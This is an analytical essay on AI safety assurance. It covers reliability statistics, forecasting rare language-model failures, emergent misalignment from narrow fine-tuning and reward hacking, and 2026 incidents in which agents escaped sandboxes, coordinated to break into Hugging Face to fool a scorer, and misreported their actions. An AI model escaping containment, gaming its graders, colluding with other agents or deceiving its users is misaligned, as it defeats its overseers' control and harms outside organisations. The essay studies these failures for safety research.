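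Aviation's software guidance set no numerical error requirements, because no available method gave enough confidence in the numbers, and relied on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarized the situation this way: certifiers demanded a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could demonstrate it, used some other, insufficient method. Airliners still flew with software certified this way. Some products are very reliable, but people generally know this only after many copies have been in use for a long time.

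Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what evidence can support, since the limit depends on the system and improves with experience.

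The main change Littlewood and Strigini would have made was to put more emphasis on confidence, including the "probability of perfection". Proofs and good practice are evidence that a program has no relevant faults, rather than that it fails at some low rate. For example, if an assessor is justifiably 99% sure that a program is perfect, and testing shows that an imperfect one would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, the overall chance of failure is at most one in a million per demand. This bound depends on the 99% being justified, and they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The argument can't be used for current language models, because nobody believes they are free of faults.

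### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best case for seeing what happens when developers go on iterating anyway. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes the report's central example, which the rule of three reproduces:

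1. The benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile.
2. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death.
3. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year.
4. The test would therefore take about 12.5 years.

At the end of it, the developer could say only that the cars were probably no worse than the benchmark. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96 × √k, so it falls to 20% of the count at 96 deaths. Cars that matched the benchmark would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

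Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that it was hopeless as a way to demonstrate safety before release.

Developers released the cars without that demonstration and gathered the miles in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most extensive results. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million miles in five areas to the end of March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the differences as numbers of crashes, which makes it possible to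 work out roughly how many there were:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | 370 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 860 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The last column reflects only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. It treats the crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the differences are much too large to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, so one more or one fewer would change it by about two percentage points. Waymo's previous edition gave this reduction as 92%.

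The comparison is sensibly designed. Waymo counts only miles driven without a human behind the wheel, and compares its crash rates over those miles with human crash rates on surface streets. It publishes 95% confidence intervals for its rates, and shows separate results only for cities where it has driven enough miles. Outsiders can download data linking the crashes to the reports Waymo must file with the federal safety regulator.

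The analysis is still the company's own, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has passed peer review. Quartz also reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are rare. In June 2025 the company refocused its website on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). That was a reasonable choice, but anyone comparing editions has to check that they count the same outcomes.

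The figures cover too few miles to show much about deaths. At the benchmark rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 220 million miles would bring 2.4 deaths on average, with a 9% chance of none. So even a record without any deaths would not have shown, at 95% confidence, that the cars did better than the benchmark. That would take about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo drives over four million miles a week, so it should have passed that distance in about July 2026.

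Reaching that distance does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because the rule of three assumes that p stays the same and that each mile is an independent trial. Zhao points out that a driverless car's software and maps change, as do the traffic and the places it drives, and that neighbouring miles aren't independent because they share the same roads and weather. Suppose a developer with Waymo's mileage released new software every month. Each version would cover about 17 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound for that version alone would be about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the benchmark.

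Pooling the miles from all software versions makes sense only if the newer versions are at least as safe as the older ones. The 220 million miles are best understood as a record of Waymo's process for changing its software, which resembles the small changes to a trusted design that Littlewood and Strigini describe. They are strong evidence about that process, because Waymo has made many changes without an obvious disaster, but they cannot rule out a serious fault in the next update.

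Self-driving cars also had advantages that many AI systems lack. People already knew how often human drivers crash, minor crashes were common enough to give early warning, and one failure could kill only a few people. A system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe cannot build up a safety record this way.

### Forecasting the worst query

So far, every trial has counted only as a success or a failure. With a language model, developers can also measure how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, and it included Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

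A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They wanted to know how large it would be for the riskiest of n queries.

For each query with elicitation probability p, they calculated a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. According to a theorem in extreme value theory, the highest values in large random samples follow one of only three families of distribution, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores belonged to the Gumbel family. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only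 one query in n exceeds, the line amounts to a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here c and k are fitted constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
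|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. The forecast is that a million queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer after about 15 attempts. Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one.

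To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to compute because the network gives a probability for every token, and it can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling. For four Anthropic models, they then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

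The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error in the probability itself was under 0.02, so the largest misses concerned tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

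Predictions were more accurate when the researchers sampled answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error in the riskiest query's probability was 0.17, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether that probability would exceed one half. They also tested whether different instructions could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error on these questions was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on those where no tested instruction had made the bad option the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

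Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, suggests calculating risks for millions of queries from a few thousand. But the experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of about a thousand, and the largest simulated deployment had only 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. Jones and colleagues say that billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation, but going from a thousand to a billion is a factor of a million. In one experiment, they also found that the method tended to overestimate risk, and more so the further it extrapolated.

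### Why a fitted tail can fail

The theorem about extreme values does not determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, and then checked that it fitted. In the second family the scores have a maximum, so the risk would level off, and in the third it would grow faster than the forecast. In Norton's terms, a fact about these particular queries licenses the extrapolation, and that fact may not hold for others.

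A small group of unusual users is enough to make the extrapolation badly wrong. In the invented example above, suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary queries. The fitted line then implies that only about one query in 2.4 billion works at least half the time, when the true rate is one in 50,000. A service with a million queries would receive about 20 of them. This problem may be worse in public use than it was in the experiments, where one model following one set of instructions wrote most of the queries about each substance.

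Users can also change their behaviour. Once somebody finds the trick, others copy it, and one query in 50,000 may become one in 500 within days. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but acknowledge that hostile users may adapt to the model. A new version of the model has different elicitation probabilities, so the developer has to measure them and fit the line again. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured scores may not describe how it behaves in use at all.

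Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method for monitoring. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities among real queries and refit the line as new queries arrive. This would catch gradual changes in what people ask, but it offers little protection when even the first failure would do serious harm.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, had tried a more theoretical approach in 2024. They asked how to estimate the probability of an output too rare for random sampling to produce. Jones and colleagues describe this as the work most closely related to theirs, but it dealt with a much simpler case, the chance that a model would choose one specific token on prompts from an artificial distribution.

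One type of method they tested uses values inside the network. A model gives every candidate token a numerical score and picks the one with the highest. Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score averages 6 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The token never wins in the sample, but if the gap follows a normal distribution, the researcher can estimate that the token would win about once in a billion prompts.

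The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has a fatter tail, and with the same average and spread it gives a rate of about 2 in 100,000, almost 20,000 times the original estimate. A thousand prompts contain too few extreme cases to show which distribution is right so far from the average. Someone who understood how the network computes the score might be able to tell, so theory could provide information here that more samples cannot.

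Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling, a more empirical method, worked better on their small models, though both types of method beat ordinary random sampling. In importance sampling, a researcher searches for prompts that make the rare output likely, tests them more often than they would naturally occur, and then corrects for the oversampling. The correction requires knowing how often each prompt would naturally occur, which is easy for an artificial distribution but not for what the public will type.

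## Emergent misalignment: an unforeseen effect of fine-tuning

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur, so somebody has to think of the failure first. In early 2025, researchers found one that apparently nobody had anticipated. After they trained a language model to write code with security holes, it began to give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend, even towards users who ask for nothing harmful.

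### The insecure-code experiment

Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on a specialised set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. The requests were ordinary, but every answer was code with a security vulnerability, given without comment or warning. As the researchers expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

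They then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it matched human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The fine-tuned model claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate rose to about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and was very low for older and smaller models.

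These rates depend heavily on the questions. The team also wrote 48 others in advance. A referee in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper pointed out that misalignment was much lower on those, at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The team replied with new results for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to those questions much more often than GPT-4o did.

Three control models helped narrow down the cause. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third, and most informative, learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the user requested vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way, so bad code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers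 matters. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a user's program without warning looks malicious, unlike one that supplies an example for a class.

### Whether anyone had predicted it

The researchers found this effect by accident. *Finding emergent misalignment*, a first-hand account by one of them, says the experiment was meant to test whether a model knows it writes insecure code. That researcher happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model rated itself. A colleague suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, and one of the answers was clearly misaligned.

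In later tests, the model gave a misaligned answer to that last question only about 5% of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. The effect was also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so researchers running a smaller experiment would probably have missed it.

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow harmful tasks would produce broader misalignment. The post doesn't say how many experts took part or what they answered, so I would give it only modest weight.

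One of *Nature*'s referees was not surprised by the result. Earlier work had found a single direction inside language models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, so the referee argued that training on a narrow dataset could be expected to undo refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that their model had mostly kept its refusals, as the napalm question suggests. It volunteered harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas the control model that complied with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. The reply is convincing, and the referee offered the explanation only after the result was public.

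### Other data and smaller models

The same referee had asked a better question, which was whether the effect was a quirk of one coding dataset. Other groups soon answered it. James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice, and the *Peer Review File* gives their rates of misaligned answers:

| Subject of the harmful training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 48% |
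| Law | 5% | 40% |
| Security | 14% | 51% |

Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%. They found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It appeared even when they fine-tuned only one of the network's many tables of weights and limited the change to one that two lists of numbers can describe. Researchers without access to a large commercial model can use these small versions to study the effect at low cost.

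In a stranger case, Betley and colleagues caused misalignment by fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. To create the data, they told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences, and then deleted the instruction. The continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

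*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the 0.5-billion-parameter result, but differences in the papers' data, training settings and standards of proof may explain why. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tries to make results comparable by testing eight models and thirteen datasets with a single procedure. It shows that models with the same score on Betley's eight questions can be misaligned in quite different ways.

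### Personas inside the network

In June 2025, four months after Betley and colleagues first released their results, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

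They then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, which had 2.1 million entries in this case. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can guess its meaning from the text that triggers it. The analysis went like this:

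1. Run both models on 44 test questions and find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
2. Add each of these features to the original model's activations and see whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the strongest ones from the fine-tuned models' activations and see whether their answers improve.
4. Look at the text that triggers the features that pass both tests.

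The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Among the models the team examined, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

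Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them villains. Strengthening a villain makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the villain's other habits. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why intent would matter. Suppose a model puts 1% weight on the assistant being a villain and 99% on its being an honest helper, and that a villain slips in insecure code 90% of the time and a helper 1%. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the weight on the villain to 48%, and two raise it to 99%. If the user asked for insecure code, a helper would supply it as readily as a villain, so the weight would stay at 1%. Training by small adjustments is not strictly Bayesian inference, but the pattern matches the results of the controls.

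Experiments with reinforcement learning gave some independent support. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so training must be able to produce broad misalignment fairly easily. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona.

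Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Even so, better pre-training text might not prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different pre-training data, including one pre-trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

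### Reward hacking

Few companies would deliberately fine-tune a product on insecure code, but many train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests. A model can then learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by cheating on the tests. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, and an internal measurement showed that its toxic-persona feature was more active than before.

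In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking led to the same broad misalignment in the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its products. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings from that study. Later training on human feedback left a model that was misaligned only in some contexts. Misalignment also fell substantially when the training instructions presented the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. As in the classroom control, a model trained to cheat with permission need not learn that it is the sort of assistant that cheats. Because the Anthropic study used realistic training, it is stronger evidence of a practical risk than the insecure-code experiment.

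### Remedies, and what they left behind

The simplest remedy, further fine-tuning on good data, looked very effective. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one answer, an ambiguous one, still counted as misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

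Diluting the bad data also seemed to help. Misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. But the toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can prevent emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues tracked one open model and concluded that learning the coding task and becoming misaligned were not separate enough for this to work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which covers more models, reports that stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the task. It also reports that a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

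Dubiński and colleagues then tested several remedies with questions that resembled the training data. For example, they mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Their other experiments had similar results:

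| Remedy | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Add 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Say that the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculate, using the model's own wrong answers | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 11.6% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Dilution had mostly hidden the misalignment. Even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture, the cue still revealed some misalignment, so the rise in the toxic-persona feature at that level may have correctly indicated a problem. Further training on good data worked much better, although about one answer in 240 was still misaligned when the cue was present, and this training took far more examples than Wang and colleagues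 had used.

The third row changes the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' best control. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1. It tied the misalignment to prompts that sounded like the training data. (GPT-4o showed almost none of this.)

Inoculation could also leave a model with triggers for the behavior it was meant to suppress. In one experiment, the researchers used training data that would normally teach a model to adopt Hitler's persona, but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This usually suppressed the persona when the model later ran without instructions. Repeating the instruction brought it back almost every time, and in some models so did telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Inoculation left fewer triggers when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers rather than another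 model's, which is closer to reinforcement learning, but this did not help every model. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, provided developers know that a model can pass standard tests and still be misaligned in other situations.

### How well iteration and theory did

Supporters of iteration can reasonably cite emergent misalignment as evidence for their approach. People who were building and testing models found the fault, and within four months others had reproduced it, located features that control it and found a way to reduce it that needs few resources. No theorist had suggested looking for it. Researchers explained it by studying networks that already showed the fault, so experiment came before theory, as LeCun would expect.

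But the first remedies passed the tests that had revealed the fault and failed on slightly different ones. The discovery also depended on a few lucky questions, which a company can't count on before each release. Scaling trends would also have been a poor guide. Given Betley and colleagues' results, a developer who had tested only GPT-3.5 would have seen very little misalignment and had no reason to expect 50% in GPT-4.1.

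The persona account does more than redescribe emergent misalignment, because it identifies something that researchers can measure and change, and that can rise before the usual tests detect a problem. Researchers still cannot use it to predict which narrow data will make a model broadly misaligned, or to explain why bad health advice should do so at a much smaller share of the training data than bad code. Betley and colleagues call the cause an open question and want a science that can predict such effects.

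### Forecasting side effects from the training data

Several groups have since tried to make such predictions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. *Training model to predict its own generalization*, a forum post, describes training models to answer questions about how training on a given set of examples would change them. This method predicted emergent misalignment better than simpler methods did. However, the post describes emergent misalignment as now one of the less surprising cases, and the method had not been tested on really hard ones.

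The largest test, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster estimates how likely a given dataset is to make a given model significantly worse in a given way, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not learned from.

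Their method starts with an AI system that reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers:

- how often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how strongly the data push towards it
- the strongest push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model chose the bad answers before fine-tuning

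The formula depends almost entirely on the strongest push of any kind. This term was included partly because of Wang and colleagues' results, which suggest that a broad persona should matter more than the topic of the data. The weights are still fitted to past cases, so the method is closer to extrapolating from past patterns than to explaining the mechanism.

Given one case where the misbehaviour appeared and one where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models scored between 48% and 65% when asked directly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored slightly below 50%.

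The method does better than chance but is not yet accurate enough to rely on. It classified 69.7% of cases correctly when half were positive, but in the full test only about 22% were positive. If it is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, then out of 100 cases in the full test it would catch about 15 of the 22 real problems and raise about 24 false alarms. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to inspect, but would still need to test the resulting model before approving a dataset.

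Forecasts would be most useful if they let developers repair the data before training. That is closer to what Biderman and colleagues urge than fixing a finished model. Chen and colleagues tried this by removing suspicious examples from a public collection of chats. The filtering reduced misbehaviour on their multiple-choice questions, but in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They also tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, without reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

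The bigger limitation is that the forecaster covers only 16 known kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest extending it to unknown kinds, but some training data may show few signs of the misbehaviour it causes. For example, Betley and others have since trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

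## The 2026 agent incidents and the call for safety cases

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment after deliberately training models on harmful data. In 2026, AI developers found unexpected misconduct in agents they were training and testing in the ordinary way, in some cases only after the agents had acted on other organisations' computers. OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to justify a frontier training run in writing before continuing it, ideally with a safety case like those required for nuclear plants.

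### What the agents did

METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from leading companies escaped from tests, falsified results or did things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its own incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods, which the company had released to a limited number of staff. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), then posted the results publicly.

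The most serious known incident happened in July, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and was running with fewer safeguards than its products have.

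According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

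METR's figures are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

### The assumptions that failed

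OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox restricted them. A developer who had seen only those models could reasonably expect a sandbox to hold if it withstood brief escape attempts. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox it used in July, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. A containment test shows only that the sandbox holds against the agents that tried to escape it, and the new agents were much more persistent.

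OpenAI had also expected the agents to work separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape takes three discoveries and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,000 isolated agents escapes is about 0.1%. If the agents can share discoveries, the chance that the group makes all three is over 99.9%. A calculation that assumes independence can be badly wrong, as with Butler and Finelli's separately written programs.

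The third assumption was that internal use and frontier training runs were the highest-risk work, so OpenAI had focused its monitoring there. It did not run its monitors on the July evaluations, and it left out many of the protections its customers get because it wanted to see what the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. Using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold.

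The benchmark made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Average scores would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that fails an impossible task gets the same score whether it stops or attacks another company.

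OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several direct warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Better tests would not have fixed this, since OpenAI already had the evidence.

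On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, crediting limited release and close monitoring with catching faults before more people got access. On the same day, its investigators connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The account was probably right about the model it described, but the timing is awkward for the case for iteration because the method had worked only where OpenAI was monitoring.

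### New safeguards and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluation that involves tools. It is also training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

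To test the expanded monitoring, OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

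A new incident on 20 September was a better test. An agent in training reached the internet despite the restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. So the monitoring worked on a new case, but the containment failed again and the human response was slow. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

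On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was not the model in the September incident. In internal tests it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

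The model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, which would help explain why a newer model could be both more useful and less trustworthy.

The decision counts in favour of iteration, since tests found a fault and the company gave up a launch because of it. But a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases. If, in the worst case, retraining never removes the fault and each test misses it 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of five retrained versions passes is 67%. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes therefore needs some other reason to believe the fault is gone.

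OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company is still holding back, as an example of waiting when a model needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. It also describes safety cases as one of its new processes.

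### Claims, arguments and evidence

As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. The practice developed largely in Britain, where it grew out of the licensing of nuclear sites after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The government required safety cases from railway operators when it privatised the railways in the 1990s, and the Ministry of Defence wrote a similar requirement into its safety standard for military equipment. Under these systems, an operator must explain why its own plant, railway or aircraft is safe, as well as follow a rulebook. This is useful for new technology because nobody has yet written adequate rules for it.

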